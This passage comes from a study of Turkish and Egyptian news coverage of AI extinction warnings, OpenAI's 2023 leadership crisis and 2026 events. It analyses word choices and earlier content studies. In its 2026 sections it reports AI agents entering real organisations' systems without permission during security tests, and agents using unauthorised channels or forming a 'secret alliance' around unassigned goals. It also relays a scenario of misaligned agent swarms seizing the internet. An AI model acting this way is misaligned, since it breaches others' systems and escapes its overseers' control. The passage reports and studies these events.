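EnterpriseAM followed the statement by asking readers, "Too sci-fi for you?" It referred those who answered yes to a podcast of more than three hours in which Lex Fridman interviews Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky is an American writer on AI who expects a superintelligent system to kill everyone, and he had declined to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. EnterpriseAM introduced him only as a "leading AI researcher" who explains why "we probably don't want to create something smarter than us". It didn't mention that he was far more pessimistic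 than many of the signatories, and it didn't refer readers to any of his critics.

This single, light-hearted recommendation is the closest any of the three Egyptian reports came to endorsing a warning. The report's next paragraph turned to the chip maker Nvidia, described as a company that "can't get enough of AI" and whose value had passed a trillion dollars the day before.

The item ran under the label "Morning must read", apart from the main foreign news, which led with the American debt ceiling. That afternoon, EnterpriseAM (2023) recapped the morning's top stories: capital rules for finance companies, a plan to make Egyptian debt easier for foreigners to trade, and committee meetings in parliament. Leaving out the extinction warning was an unremarkable choice for a business newsletter, but it suggests the item was given little weight.

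### Hinton's departure in later Egyptian texts

The spring reports mention Hinton's resignation only in passing. On 31 May EnterpriseAM listed him among the signatories and noted that he had recently left Google "to speak publicly about the potential threat of AI", which matches his own account.

By about May 2024 the explanation had changed, and EnterpriseAM wrote that Hinton had left after an "epiphany" about the dangers of superintelligence. That may explain why he was worried, but not why he resigned. The item was mostly about AI's economic and military effects. Hinton expected the gains from AI to go to the rich rather than to "the people whose jobs get lost", thought a universal basic income might help, and wanted new Geneva Conventions for military AI.

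The Bibliotheca Alexandrina, the large modern library in Alexandria, also covers the story in its bilingual science magazine, SCIplanet. The article, *AI*, is undated but cites the Nobel Prize website, so it may well have appeared after Hinton won his prize in October 2024. It quotes his old estimate of 30 to 50 years but does not make clear that he meant the time until machines became smarter than people. It refers to "existential threats" and to risks that "may be catastrophic", and concludes that regulation can preserve AI's benefits while reducing its risks. A young reader would not learn from it how the catastrophe might happen.

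### Arabic reports from outside Egypt

Egyptians also follow pan-Arab channels such as Al Jazeera, which Qatar funds, and Sky News Arabia, which broadcasts from Abu Dhabi. Their reports may have reached more Egyptians than the three described above, but Egyptian editors did not choose or word them. *AI poses ‘risk of extinction’, tech CEOs warn* (Hale, 2023) covered the extinction statement for Al Jazeera's English site. Many of the signatories were academics, but the headline mentions only company heads, which makes it easier to suspect a commercial motive. The article is not evidence of what the network's Arabic newsroom wrote.

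Almutalee's *الأب الروحي للذكاء الإصطناعي جيفري هينتون يعلن قراره بترك غوغل* (AI's spiritual father Geoffrey Hinton announces his decision to leave Google) is an Arabic report from a site that does not appear to be Egyptian. It opens with a statement in quotation marks that Hinton had helped develop a technology that had become dangerous to the world, and had therefore stopped working for its giant. This presents his resignation as a break with Google on grounds of conscience. The report gives Hinton's own reason only two paragraphs later.

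*Al-ab al-ruhi*, "the spiritual father", is a common Arabic equivalent of the English nickname "godfather". It suggests a founder or mentor, is less associated with gangster films, and lends some moral authority to a man warning against his own work.

### Arabic words for extinction

Without an Arabic report from Egypt, we don't know which Arabic words Egyptian editors chose in 2023. EnterpriseAM now offers its newsletter in Arabic as well as English, so an Arabic edition from 31 May 2023, if one survives, would be a good place to look.

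*Inqirad* is the ordinary Arabic word for the extinction of a species. Arabic speakers use it for dinosaurs, and they call an endangered animal "threatened with *inqirad*". Like the Turkish *yok olma*, it means dying out and doesn't imply a killer. It is the closest match for "extinction" in the English statement, and a faithful headline could begin *al-hadd min khatar al-inqirad*, "reducing the risk of extinction". The Arabic word for deliberate killing is *ibada*, "extermination", which is also part of the term for genocide.

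هلا كندا (Hala Canada), an Arabic-language site in Canada, reported a warning by the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy that rapid development "may threaten" (*qad yuhaddid*) "the extinction of humanity" (*inqirad al-bashariyya*). The particle *qad* marks the verb as only possible, yet the same sentence gives his estimate as 99.9 percent within a hundred years. Further down, the item cites a figure of 5 percent from a survey of more than 2,700 experts. *Qad* would have suited either number, so readers can't tell how likely extinction is from an Arabic headline with *qad*, or from a Turkish one with *-abilir*.

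*Fana'* means perishing or passing away, and it has religious associations. The Quran uses a word from the same root to say that everyone on earth will perish and only God will remain, and in Sufism *fana'* is the loss of the self in God. A headline with *fana'* would sound graver and more final than one with *inqirad*, and might make some readers think more of the fate of all created things than of a risk that governments could reduce. A search found no Arabic news reports on AI that used *fana'*, in Egypt or elsewhere.

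"The end of humanity" is the loosest of the three expressions. *Nihaya*, "end", recalls the end of the world and leaves open whether everyone dies. It appeared in Arabic writing about AI before 2023. *كيف سيبدو مستقبل البشرية في ظل التطور المتسارع للذكاء الاصطناعي؟* (What will humanity's future look like as AI rapidly develops?; الراوي, 2020), an article for the pan-Arab site Noon Post, begins by quoting Stephen Hawking as predicting *nihayat al-bashar*, "the end of humans", if machines learn to design their own algorithms. Hawking did warn in 2014 that AI could end the human race, but the quotation also credits him with Musk's comparison of AI to summoning demons.

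## How the turmoil at AI companies was reported, 2023 to 2026

Sam Altman lost his job as head of OpenAI half a year after he signed the extinction statement, and regained it within five days. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI systems had entered other organisations' computers without permission during tests. That September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down. Editors could report these as events, whereas the warnings of spring 2023 had mostly concerned the future. Eight Turkish and Egyptian reports cover the events of 2026, but searches found none on Altman's dismissal.

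### Altman's dismissal and the Q* rumour

OpenAI's board removed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, after a "deliberate review process", as quoted in DW's *Sam Altman* (2023). The board said he had not been consistently candid with it but gave no examples. According to ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, Greg Brockman then resigned as OpenAI's president and two senior colleagues followed him. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI brings back Sam Altman as CEO just days after his firing* (2023) reported that by late Tuesday the company had agreed in principle to take Altman back under a different board.

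Editors could present OpenAI's dismissal of Sam Altman as a safety dispute, a boardroom fight or a business story. The Philadelphia Inquirer combined the first two, describing a "short but chaotic power struggle" that underscored conflicts over how to build AI safely. The safety explanation had some support because Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, sat on the board that dismissed Altman. Elon Musk wrote that Sutskever would not have taken such drastic action unless he felt it was absolutely necessary. But Sutskever soon expressed regret and, according to the BBC's *Sam Altman*, signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return.

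Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told staff in a memo that the board's decision to fire Sam Altman was not a response to problems with safety or finances. He blamed a breakdown in communication between Altman and the board. The memo is weak evidence, because Lightcap was not on the board and a company in crisis has reason to reassure its employees. A later article, *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, draws on a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey and describes "conflicts, accusations, and shifting alliances". That description best fits a boardroom fight, although people who have stopped trusting each other may also disagree about safety.

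Reuters then reported a more dramatic explanation. Two anonymous sources said several OpenAI researchers had written to the board about a discovery that, as Fortune (2023) put it, could "potentially threaten the human race". The discovery came from a project called Q* (pronounced "Q-star"), whose system had solved mathematics problems at about primary-school level. That is harmless in itself, but a mathematics problem usually has one right answer, and a system that reliably finds it may be reasoning, whereas a chatbot might only be producing plausible text. Some people at OpenAI therefore thought Q* could be a breakthrough towards artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people at most kinds of intellectual work.

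The Reuters report included several cautions, which Pakistani readers could find in The Express Tribune's *OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster*. The agency had not seen the letter, and its sources called it one factor in a longer list of grievances. One source said OpenAI had acknowledged both the project and the letter in a message to staff. A company spokesperson said the message only alerted staff to media stories, without commenting on their accuracy. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery "Q-Star"* added that a source had told the technology site The Verge that the board never received such a letter. If that is right, the letter played no part in the dismissal. The evidence for the project is stronger, because The Information described the Q* work without relying on the letter.

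Five searches in Turkish and one in Arabic returned almost nothing but English pages, so it remains unclear whether Turkish or Egyptian newspapers printed the rumour, and with which of these cautions. As with the spring warnings in Egypt, the lack of results probably reflects the limits of the search more than silence in the press. The Express Tribune, a newspaper outside the West, printed Reuters' doubts along with the rumour, and any Turkish or Egyptian Reuters subscriber could have done the same. For Egypt, EnterpriseAM's issues of 19 to 23 November 2023 would be a good place to start.

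### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a security test had led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The intruders were AI agents, systems that carry out a series of steps on a computer without a person directing each one. According to a Reuters story that Daily Maverick published as *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026), Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test sessions and found three incidents, the earliest in April, in which its Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. The models were supposed to search a simulated network for hidden information and had been told that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that helped with the tests had left them connected.

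Anthropic suspended all its cyber evaluations on 23 July, the day it began the review, and notified the three organisations four days later. Two of them had noticed nothing. OpenAI also paused some of its training during these months, but none of the eight Turkish and Egyptian reports is about that pause.

Turkey's state-run Anadolu Agency covered the disclosure on 31 July in *Anthropic, Claude modellerinin güvenlik testlerinde 3 kuruluşun sistemlerine izinsiz eriştiğini açıkladı* (Anthropic discloses that Claude models accessed three organisations' systems without permission in security tests). Reuters and the AP both used "hacked", the AP in ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026). Anadolu's English service used "breached" in its headline. The Turkish phrase, *izinsiz erişim* ("unauthorised access"), is the mildest of these and matches Anthropic's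 own account, but it can also describe minor incidents, such as an employee opening the wrong file. Turkish has a blunter verb, *hacklemek* ("to hack"), which Habertürk used in September.

Anadolu Agency took its information from Anthropic's blog post, and the opening paragraphs of its report quote nobody else. Most of the 2023 reports had come through AP, AFP or the BBC, but an Anadolu journalist in Ankara, Aybüke İnal Kamacı, signed this one. Working directly from the company's text meant the report didn't depend on a foreign newsroom, but it also passed on the company's wording.

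Anadolu's report could mislead a Turkish reader in two places. It quoted the post as saying that the models had reached the organisations' *üretim altyapısı*, a literal translation of "production infrastructure". Programmers use "production" for the live systems that customers depend on, but *üretim* ordinarily means manufacturing, so someone outside the trade might think that Claude had got into three factories. Anadolu also wrote that the misunderstanding had allowed the models to reach the internet "by going outside the test environment" (*test ortamının dışına çıkarak*). That sounds a little like an escape, whereas Reuters described a connection that people had left open by mistake.

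The rest of the report is informative. Anadolu explained that in the exercise a model receives a fictional scenario and must break into another machine to capture a "flag", so readers could see that the models were pursuing the task they had been given. The case resembles the harmful intermediate aims that Bengio listed in 2023. It is also an ordinary configuration error, and nothing in it suggests that harming anyone was the models' goal.

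The Egyptian coverage began before Anthropic's disclosure. By 25 July the website of Akhbar el-Yom, the state publishing house behind the daily Al-Akhbar, had run a report on OpenAI under the headline *الذكاء الاصطناعي خارج السيطرة| عجز تقني يضع «OpenAI» في قفص الاتهام* (AI out of control: technical failure puts OpenAI in the dock). "Out of control" (*kharij al-saytara*) is the language of existential risk. The second half of the headline is about something more familiar, a company that has to answer for a fault in its product. *Qafas al-ittiham*, literally "the cage of accusation", is the enclosure where defendants sit in an Egyptian courtroom. Akhbar el-Yom was much harsher on OpenAI than Anadolu was on Anthropic a week later, though both belong to the state. There is no sign that either government had a view on the matter.

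Youm7 was still following the Hugging Face affair in mid-September. Its reporter Heba El-Sayed, السيد (2026), wrote in *تقرير يكشف دور وكلاء OpenAI في اختراق Hugging Face* (Report reveals the role of OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face breach) that, according to new research, the agents had tried to reach the platform and look for security holes as early as May. The newspaper filed the article under science and technology, with keywords about cyberattacks and hacked accounts. The headline and summary deal only with computer security and contain no prediction about humanity.

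The word for "agent" can mislead readers in both Arabic and Turkish. Youm7's headline used *wukala' OpenAI*, and a *wakil* is normally a person who acts for someone else, such as a lawyer or a dealer. Readers who saw only the headline might suppose that OpenAI's representatives had broken into a rival, though the summary specified "artificial intelligence agents". In Turkish, *ajan* is the everyday word for a spy, so when Habertürk wrote that hundreds of OpenAI's *ajan* had "infiltrated" (*sızarak*) Hugging Face, it read like a report on espionage. Both words are standard translations of the technical term, so neither newsroom was being sensational, but they suggest intentions that the English term mostly leaves open.

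### Amodei's call to slow down

On Saturday 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay titled *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted independent evaluators inside AI companies with much the same access as employees. He also wanted coordination with China and coordination between the companies, for which he sought protection from American competition law. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind voiced support.

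This was a change of mind for Amodei, who had signed the extinction statement in 2023 but did not think then that slowing AI development made much sense. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*, an Indian article, reports his reasoning that the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out serious deception or cyberattacks, while current ones provide far more evidence about how they fail. He now thought that an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could reduce the risk substantially if developers used the time well. He also warned that within six to twelve months, without better safeguards, AI might be able to direct swarms of agents that could seize large parts of the internet.

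Two English-language newspapers in Turkey began their reports with almost the same sentence. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic boss Amodei calls for AI slowdown* reported that Amodei had called on firms "to slow down the development of the powerful technology, amid mounting worries". Daily Sabah's *AI leaders call to slow development amid fears for humanity's future* (2026) used "mounting concerns" instead, but the wording was otherwise nearly identical. Both newspapers were evidently editing the same agency text, probably AFP's, because the AFP story published by Gulf News as *Anthropic boss calls for AI slowdown, Altman and Musk agree* has nearly the same headline as the Hürriyet version.

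Neither of the other two headlines contains the phrase "fears for humanity's future". Gulf News described the danger more concretely, as rogue agents seizing the internet, in a line under its headline. Daily Sabah credited "agencies" in the plural, so the phrase may come from another source, but the result resembles the newspaper's treatment of the AP story in June 2023. The wording is also vague, since a reader could take "humanity's future" to mean extinction or mass unemployment.

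Hürriyet Daily News filed its report under Economy. It quoted Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, accusing his former employers of "gambling with our lives", the closest any of the eight reports came to mentioning death. It also printed Amodei's view that not building the technology "deprives humanity of benefits", which showed readers that he still wanted to build it even though he was asking for a slowdown.

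*Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development*, published in the English edition of the conservative pro-government daily Yeni Şafak, described Coxon more mildly, as someone worried that AI firms put competition before safety. The article mainly listed endorsements, with Musk, Altman and Hassabis each approving of the plan and nobody opposing it. But it also reported the reasoning behind the plan, which is that humans may lose control over models that can improve themselves, and that commercial incentives create a "race to the bottom" that could worsen cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption.

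The fullest report, Habertürk's *Yapay zekada “kontrollü ilerleme” çağrısı* (A call for "controlled progress" in AI), is in Turkish and relies on the Guardian, a British newspaper. Its headline is softer than Amodei's request, because *ilerleme* means "progress" or "advance" and only the text below mentions slowing. The article also reports that some AI experts doubted his scenario, in which a more advanced group of agents takes over the whole internet and causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It adds that David Krueger, the computer scientist whose comments Daily Sabah had printed in 2023, thought the plan did not go far enough and wanted an international moratorium with no end date.

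Habertürk's translation changed the argument slightly in two places. It quotes the experts as saying the scenario is *özellikle olası olmadığını*, which reads as "especially unlikely". The English was very probably "not especially likely", a much milder doubt. Habertürk also calls the agents in the scenario *yanlış yönlendirilmiş*, "wrongly directed", where Amodei most likely wrote "misaligned". A misaligned system pursues goals its makers did not intend. "Wrongly directed" suggests that somebody gave it bad orders, so a reader could conclude that better orders would solve the problem.

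In Cairo, the private daily Al-Shorouk reported the essay on the day it came out, under the headline *أنثروبيك: قطاع الذكاء الاصطناعي بحاجة إلى إبطاء وتيرة تطوير النماذج الجديدة بسبب مخاطرها على البشر* (Anthropic: AI sector needs to slow the development of new models because of their risks to humans). It credited Bloomberg and followed the agency's report closely. Al-Shorouk called the company "Anthropic BBC" because Anthropic's full name ends in "PBC", for public benefit corporation, and Arabic has no letter for *p*.

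Al-Shorouk's short report included the limits of what Amodei asked for. It quoted him as saying that a slower pace does not mean an end to training or technical progress, and that its purpose is to give companies time to align and secure their models while outside evaluators check the work. EnterpriseAM had left out the equivalent limit when it covered the pause letter. The difference may be due more to the sources than to the editors, because Amodei had stated his disclaimer in a sentence that was easy to quote.

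Al-Shorouk also gave his two main reasons, AI's ability to improve itself and the Hugging Face incident. It said that in the incident a group of agents formed a "secret alliance" (*tahaluf sirri*) to deal with goals nobody had assigned to them. Business Standard, describing the same incident, wrote of "unauthorised communication channels". An alliance implies much more than the use of a channel, because its members share a purpose and some loyalty. The phrase may be Bloomberg's or the translator's.

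### From predictions to recorded events

The eight reports differ considerably in how grave a danger they put before the reader.

| Date (2026) | Outlet | Language | People or sources cited | Gravest wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 25 July | Akhbar el-Yom | Arabic | None in the headline | AI "out of control" |
| 31 July | Anadolu Agency | Turkish | Anthropic | "Unauthorised access" to three organisations |
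| 12 September | Al-Shorouk | Arabic | Amodei | "Severe risks" that may threaten humans |
| 13 September | Hürriyet Daily News | English | Amodei, Coxon, Altman, Musk | "Gambling with our lives" |
| 13 September | Daily Sabah | English | Amodei | "Fears for humanity's future" |
| Mid-September | Yeni Şafak | English | Amodei, Musk, Altman, Hassabis, Coxon | Humans may lose control of AI |
| Mid-September | Habertürk | Turkish | Amodei, Altman, Musk, Hassabis, Krueger, unnamed sceptics | Agents seize the whole internet |
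| 16 September | Youm7 | Arabic | Unnamed researchers | Breach of a platform |

None of these reports uses the word "extinction" (*inqirad* in the three Arabic ones) in its headline or opening paragraph. The closest phrase is Al-Shorouk's "may threaten humans" (*qad tuhaddid al-bashar*). Yeni Şafak took four dangers from Amodei's essay: loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption. Editors who reported him faithfully had no reason to add extinction, so Turkish or Egyptian caution is a poor explanation for its absence.

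The verb forms in the reports changed once there were recorded incidents to describe. CNN Türk's 2023 headline relied on the suffix *-abilir* ("could"), whereas Anadolu and Youm7 reported the incidents in the past tense. The suffix returned in Habertürk's account of Amodei's scenario, in which agents "could seize" (*ele geçirebileceği*) the internet. A Turkish reader can therefore see exactly where the record ends and the prediction begins, although the two sentences are side by side and the first makes the second sound more plausible.

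People can disagree about how much the incidents support the prediction. They show that existing systems can enter real computers that nobody meant them to enter, which weakens the objection that AI lacks the means to act in the world. They do not show a system resisting its operators' attempts to stop it, and one hacked platform is a long way from the entire internet. Of the eight reports, only Habertürk's includes people who question that step. The incidents' bearing on the hype objection is a separate dispute, but the reports gave readers an event to argue about, which the extinction statement did not.

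The reports also came to describe a narrower danger that was easier to picture. In 2023, few reports besides TRT World's explained how the harm might come about. In 2026, Al-Shorouk and Yeni Şafak each gave a reason in one sentence by mentioning what the agents had done. The comparison over time is weaker for Egypt than for Turkey because the Egyptian reports from 2023 are all in English and those from 2026 are all in Arabic. Some of the difference may therefore reflect the kind of newspaper rather than the year.

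Company heads dominate the later reports even more than the earlier ones. Amodei is the main voice in all five reports on the slowdown, and his supporters in them run rival laboratories. Academic scientists, prominent in the spring of 2023, are almost absent, apart from Krueger. The companies were also the first source for what had gone wrong. Anadolu's report on Anthropic's incidents relies on the company's own investigation, while Youm7 mentioned new research on the Hugging Face affair. A company that publishes its own failures is somewhat credible, because publishing them brings it no obvious benefit, but it also decides which details to release.

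These headlines and opening paragraphs do not mention Turkey or Egypt, and neither did the reports of 2023. Neither Reuters nor Anadolu named the three organisations in its account of the disclosure of the break-ins. A reporter in Ankara or Cairo could easily have asked whether one of the three was Turkish or Egyptian, or whether local companies that use Hugging Face had been affected.

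## What content analyses of AI coverage found

The news reports discussed so far came from searches for coverage of the warnings, so they cannot show what share of an outlet's AI coverage dealt with danger. Seven studies of Turkish coverage and one of Egyptian coverage examined AI news in general. Their results seem to conflict. In two of the Turkish studies, roughly seven in ten items presented AI favourably, while in another, more than half presented it as a threat.

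Much of the conflict probably comes from the way the researchers chose their texts. The studies also use "threat" broadly, usually for things like lost jobs, fraud or cloned voices. None of the three Turkish studies with full counts had a category for extinction, so a reader has to look for extinction stories in the headlines and summaries.

### Hürriyet and Sabah in 2019

*Framing Discourses in Turkish News Coverage Regarding Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (Sarısakaloğlu, 2021) provides a baseline from before ChatGPT. It covers 209 articles that Hürriyet and Sabah published on their websites in 2019.

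The method follows the communication scholar Robert Entman, who held that a frame has up to four elements: a definition of the problem, a cause or responsible actor, a moral judgement and a recommended remedy. Sarısakaloğlu recorded which of these elements each article contained and in what form, then sorted the articles into five groups using cluster analysis, a statistical procedure that groups items that share many features. Each group became a frame, so the frames came from the articles rather than from a list drawn up in advance.

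| Frame | Articles | Share of the 209 | Positive or very positive tone | Negative or very negative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as assistant or supporter | 56 | 26.8% | 72.1% | 6.2% |
| Economic benefit | 45 | 21.5% | 66.7% | 5.8% |
| Elimination of human error | 41 | 19.6% | 50.7% | 9.5% |
| Human replacement | 36 | 17.2% | 17.8% | 51.4% |
| Ethical concerns | 31 | 14.8% | 10.5% | 49.3% |

The first three frames are favourable and cover 142 articles, or 68 percent. The tone was less one-sided, at about 48 percent positive, 31 percent neutral and 21 percent negative when weighted by the size of each frame.

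The favourable articles covered topics such as walking sticks for blind people, robots that keep the elderly company, early cancer diagnosis and cars that make fewer mistakes than drivers. The concerns about "human replacement" were mostly about the jobs of cashiers, waiters, journalists, lawyers and others. The "ethical concerns" were mainly privacy and the misuse of data, which most of the articles mentioned without going into detail.

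Sarısakaloğlu's list of problems includes neither extinction nor loss of control, which suggests that the two newspapers rarely covered them. They may still have mentioned them, because cluster analysis detects only recurring patterns, and a few articles about warnings such as Hawking's could easily have been grouped with others. The coverage also did not explicitly discuss biased algorithms, one of the present harms that critics of the extinction warnings want discussed first. Fear of distant dangers was therefore not displacing that subject in these two newspapers in 2019.

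The 68 percent figure has several limits. Hürriyet published 1,371 articles on AI that year, and Sabah published 592. Sarısakaloğlu gave preference to those that explicitly named opportunities or risks, so the figure describes articles that discussed AI's merits, not all articles that mentioned AI. One person did all the coding, and another coder might have classified the articles differently. Both newspapers belong to groups close to the government. Sarısakaloğlu excluded Sözcü, an opposition paper with a similar circulation, because it published fewer than 15 articles on AI that year.

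### Two hand-picked samples

Nacaroğlu and Savcı (2023) found the most threats of any of the studies, and their sample is also the closest in time to the warnings. For *Yapay Zekânın Medyada Sunumu ve Yükselişi* (The media presentation and rise of artificial intelligence), they chose 30 texts from CNN Türk and the Turkish services of Euronews and the BBC, most of them from the first eight months of 2023. They labelled each text "opportunity" (*olanak*), "threat or danger" (*tehdit/tehlike*), or both.

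The totals differ slightly between the paper's conclusion and its table. In the conclusion, 16 texts present AI as a threat, 8 as an opportunity and 6 as both, but the labels in the table add up to 18, 8 and 4. The difference is probably due to two texts, a BBC explainer about jobs and a CNN Türk report on a system that reads people's thoughts. The table labels both as threats, but the discussion adds that each has a favourable side. The share of texts presenting AI only as a threat is 53 percent by the conclusion's count and 60 percent by the table's.

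Some of the individual classifications are also debatable. An article about the European Parliament approving its AI law is listed as a threat in the table but as an opportunity in the discussion. It can be seen as either, since the law is good news but also reminds readers of the danger. In July 2023 Euronews published two articles, two days apart, on the same employment report by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The first, on AI affecting the quality of jobs more than their number, was classified as an opportunity, and the second, on the danger to jobs in medicine, finance and law, as a threat.

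Five of the 18 threats in the table relay warnings from that spring:

- Euronews reported in May that Hinton considered the threat from AI more urgent than climate change. It added that he did not support the six-month pause and wanted more resources for working out what to do.
- The BBC reported Hinton's remarks after he left Google, among them that chatbots might soon hold more information than a human brain.
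- Another BBC article, on Steve Wozniak's fear that AI would make fraud harder to detect, described the pause letter, including its GPT-4 threshold and its six months.
- CNN Türk ran Wozniak's warning under a headline telling the industry to stop developing AI, which is much more than the pause letter asked for.
- The BBC's explainer about jobs mentioned the warning by the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind that AI could lead to humanity's extinction.

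So both reports on Hinton fall into the threat category. Nacaroğlu and Savcı justify this for the Euronews article partly by Hinton's authority, calling him a competent voice who knows the field in all its dimensions and can at least foresee the dangers. This assesses Hinton more than how Euronews presented him. The threat label also leaves out that he recommended research rather than a halt.

According to their summaries, only the last of the five articles mentions extinction, as one point in a piece mainly about work and regulation. The other threats include job losses, the Hollywood actors' strike, false news sites and Harari's idea that AI might found a religion. The article on the strike calls AI an "existential threat" (*varoluşsal tehdit*) to the creative professions. Counting Turkish news articles that contain that phrase would therefore overestimate the coverage of existential risk.

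Nacaroğlu and Savcı conclude that the most important concern in texts that presented AI as a threat was that it might escape human control. They mention this concern explicitly in their summaries of only two such texts, a CNN Türk item on Wozniak and a Euronews story about a military drone that attacked its own operator in a simulation. They may have seen the theme in other texts too, but their conclusion looks more like a reading of the sample than a count.

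The study's summary of the BBC's explainer uses the phrase *insanlığın yok olmasına yol açabileceği*, which is nearly identical to the wording of CNN Türk's headline on the extinction statement. If the phrase comes from the BBC's Turkish text, that slightly strengthens the suspicion that CNN Türk took its wording from the BBC.

The sample cannot support a claim about the Turkish media as a whole. The researchers picked texts that seemed typical, which is what they mean by calling the sample representative, and they do not report how many they picked from. At least one text, on DeepMind's work on protein shapes, seems to date from 2020, well outside the year they meant to cover.

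For *Risk, Threat, Excitement*, a report for the journalism organisation NewsLabTurkey, Atasever and Koçer scanned a much larger pool of 14,000 articles from 2018 to 2023 and chose 50 for close reading. Their outlets included TRT Haber, Cumhuriyet, OdaTV, T24 and Gazete Duvar, a wider political range than Hürriyet and Sabah.

In their report, Atasever and Koçer ask newsrooms to abandon "moral panic". Sociologists usually use this term for public alarm out of proportion to its cause, but Atasever and Koçer describe a panic that can take the form of either excitement or anxiety, so an overexcited article about miracle cures would also count. The report is therefore not proof that Turkish newspapers spread fear of AI. Atasever and Koçer don't give the number of panicky articles in their summary of the findings. They also used "risk" and "threat" as search words, alongside "benefit", "health"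 and "education", and then selected 50 texts by hand. A sample chosen this way can show how journalists write about risk but not how often they do it.

They recommend that news organisations rely more on data and give technology editors more say over AI stories. They also point to confusion over how to translate "generative AI", a smaller example of the translation problems that affected Turkish reports of the warnings.

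### Four months of television news

Köse, Güner and Turgut (2024), in *Yapay Zekâ Haberlerinde Kullanılan Çerçeveler* (Frames used in artificial intelligence news), watched all the main news programmes of ATV, Show TV and Now from 1 January to 30 April 2024 and noted every item on AI. They chose these channels because they had the highest ratings and accessible archives.

There were 38 items on AI, about three per channel per month. Viewers who relied on these programmes heard very little about AI of any kind.

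ATV accounted for 22 of the items, Show TV for 10 and Now for 6. The researchers judged 27 positive and 11 negative, and assigned each to one of five frames common in news research.

| Frame | What the news item stresses | Items | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic consequences | Material gains, losses or costs | 13 (34%) | 12 | 1 |
| Responsibility | Who caused a problem or should solve it | 9 (24%) | 9 | 0 |
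| Human interest | A person's story, told with emotion | 7 (18%) | 6 | 1 |
| Morality | Religious or moral principles | 6 (16%) | 0 | 6 |
| Conflict | A clash between people, groups or institutions | 3 (8%) | 0 | 3 |

The "economic" items included light stories about a robot that makes coffee and a shoe with AI support. The human interest items included hologram performances by dead singers such as Cem Karaca and Müslüm Gürses, and a robot dog walking in Istanbul's Taksim Square. Most of the negative items were about the theft of people's identities or voices. ATV and Show TV both reported that somebody had used AI to imitate the television presenter Defne Samyeli, and both warned that companies were after people's voices.

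Köse and colleagues quote headlines from 21 of the 38 items, and none concerns extinction. A warning of extinction would almost certainly have counted as negative, and seven of the 11 negative items are among those quoted, so at most four items could have been about extinction. There may have been some, because the researchers write that some negative items pointed to a "risk for humanity", but they use similarly strong language for ordinary dangers.

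The absence also doesn't show that these channels ignored the warnings when they were news, because the study period began seven months after the extinction statement. The channels' bulletins from 29 March to 2 June 2023 would show whether they covered the warnings, and may still be available on YouTube, where the researchers found their material.

The positive share is probably a little high. Köse and colleagues coded each item by its headline and main thrust, and they noticed that many favourable items contained a "but" (*ama*) that introduced a risk. Some of their coding decisions are also odd. The "responsibility" frame is supposed to cover blame and solutions, but they used it for reports on the first chip in a human brain because they reasoned that technology was taking responsibility for improving lives. They also counted a report on a ban on artificial meat, whose only obvious connection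 to AI is the word *yapay* ("artificial").

Turkish researchers have not been building on each other's work on AI coverage. Köse and colleagues wrote that they had found no earlier framing study of AI news, although Sarısakaloğlu's had come out three years before. The two studies use different frames and scales for tone, so the similarity between their shares of favourable coverage, 68 and 71 percent, is partly a coincidence and doesn't show that coverage stayed the same between 2019 and 2024.

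### The business press and other Turkish studies

The largest collection comes from a 2025 business administration thesis, *Yapay Zeka-İşgücü Dinamiklerinin Sektörel Çerçevelenmesi* (The sectoral framing of AI and workforce dynamics), which covers 978 texts that six Turkish business publications printed between 2020 and 2025. The publications presented AI mainly as an opportunity to transform whole industries, and wrote more about the jobs it would create than about those it would destroy. The thesis calls this "embedded optimism", meaning that the publications treated effects on workers as a natural part of modernisation rather than as a separate problem.

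The thesis is about the workforce and does not address extinction, but the five years it covers include the spring of 2023. Business titles were optimistic about AI and work over the period as a whole despite the warnings, though the overall result may hide a few gloomier weeks. The thesis advises companies to take a more balanced approach to risk and ethics than the coverage encourages.

*A Representation of AI Technology in Turkish News Media and YouTube Journalism*, a 2025 conference paper, also covers YouTube, which many people in Turkey use as an alternative to established news outlets. It describes a "tension between optimism and skepticism" that varies by story, and lists fears of automation and ethical dilemmas among the main themes. The study is interpretive, and its abstract gives no figures on whether YouTube journalists were more worried than newspapers. That comparison would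 be useful because independent journalists on YouTube have less reason to repeat an agency's text or a ministry's enthusiasm.

Gencel Bek (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Press*, reports research on Turkish newspapers in an eight-page book chapter. The abstract refers to findings and recommendations but does not include them, so the chapter cannot count as evidence for either side.

### Egyptian newspapers and their newsrooms

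Abdel-Hamid (2022) analysed AI coverage on three Egyptian news sites (Al-Ahram's portal, Youm7 and Cairo 24) and surveyed 125 Egyptian journalists. The Arabic study, *Egyptian Digital Newspapers' Dealing with The Fields of Artificial Intelligence*, is indexed in the Mandumah database.

The abstract lists ten fields in which the three sites described AI being used, including education, medicine, the military, industry, farming, cybersecurity, and tourism together with the pilgrimages to Mecca. It gives no counts, so readers cannot calculate how much of the coverage was favourable. Abdel-Hamid set out to record where AI was in use and how society benefited, so the study was unlikely to pick up warnings about future machines. It also appeared in September 2022, six months before the pause letter. It shows that Egyptian sites were already describing AI as a useful tool in many fields when the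 warnings arrived, but not how they covered those warnings.

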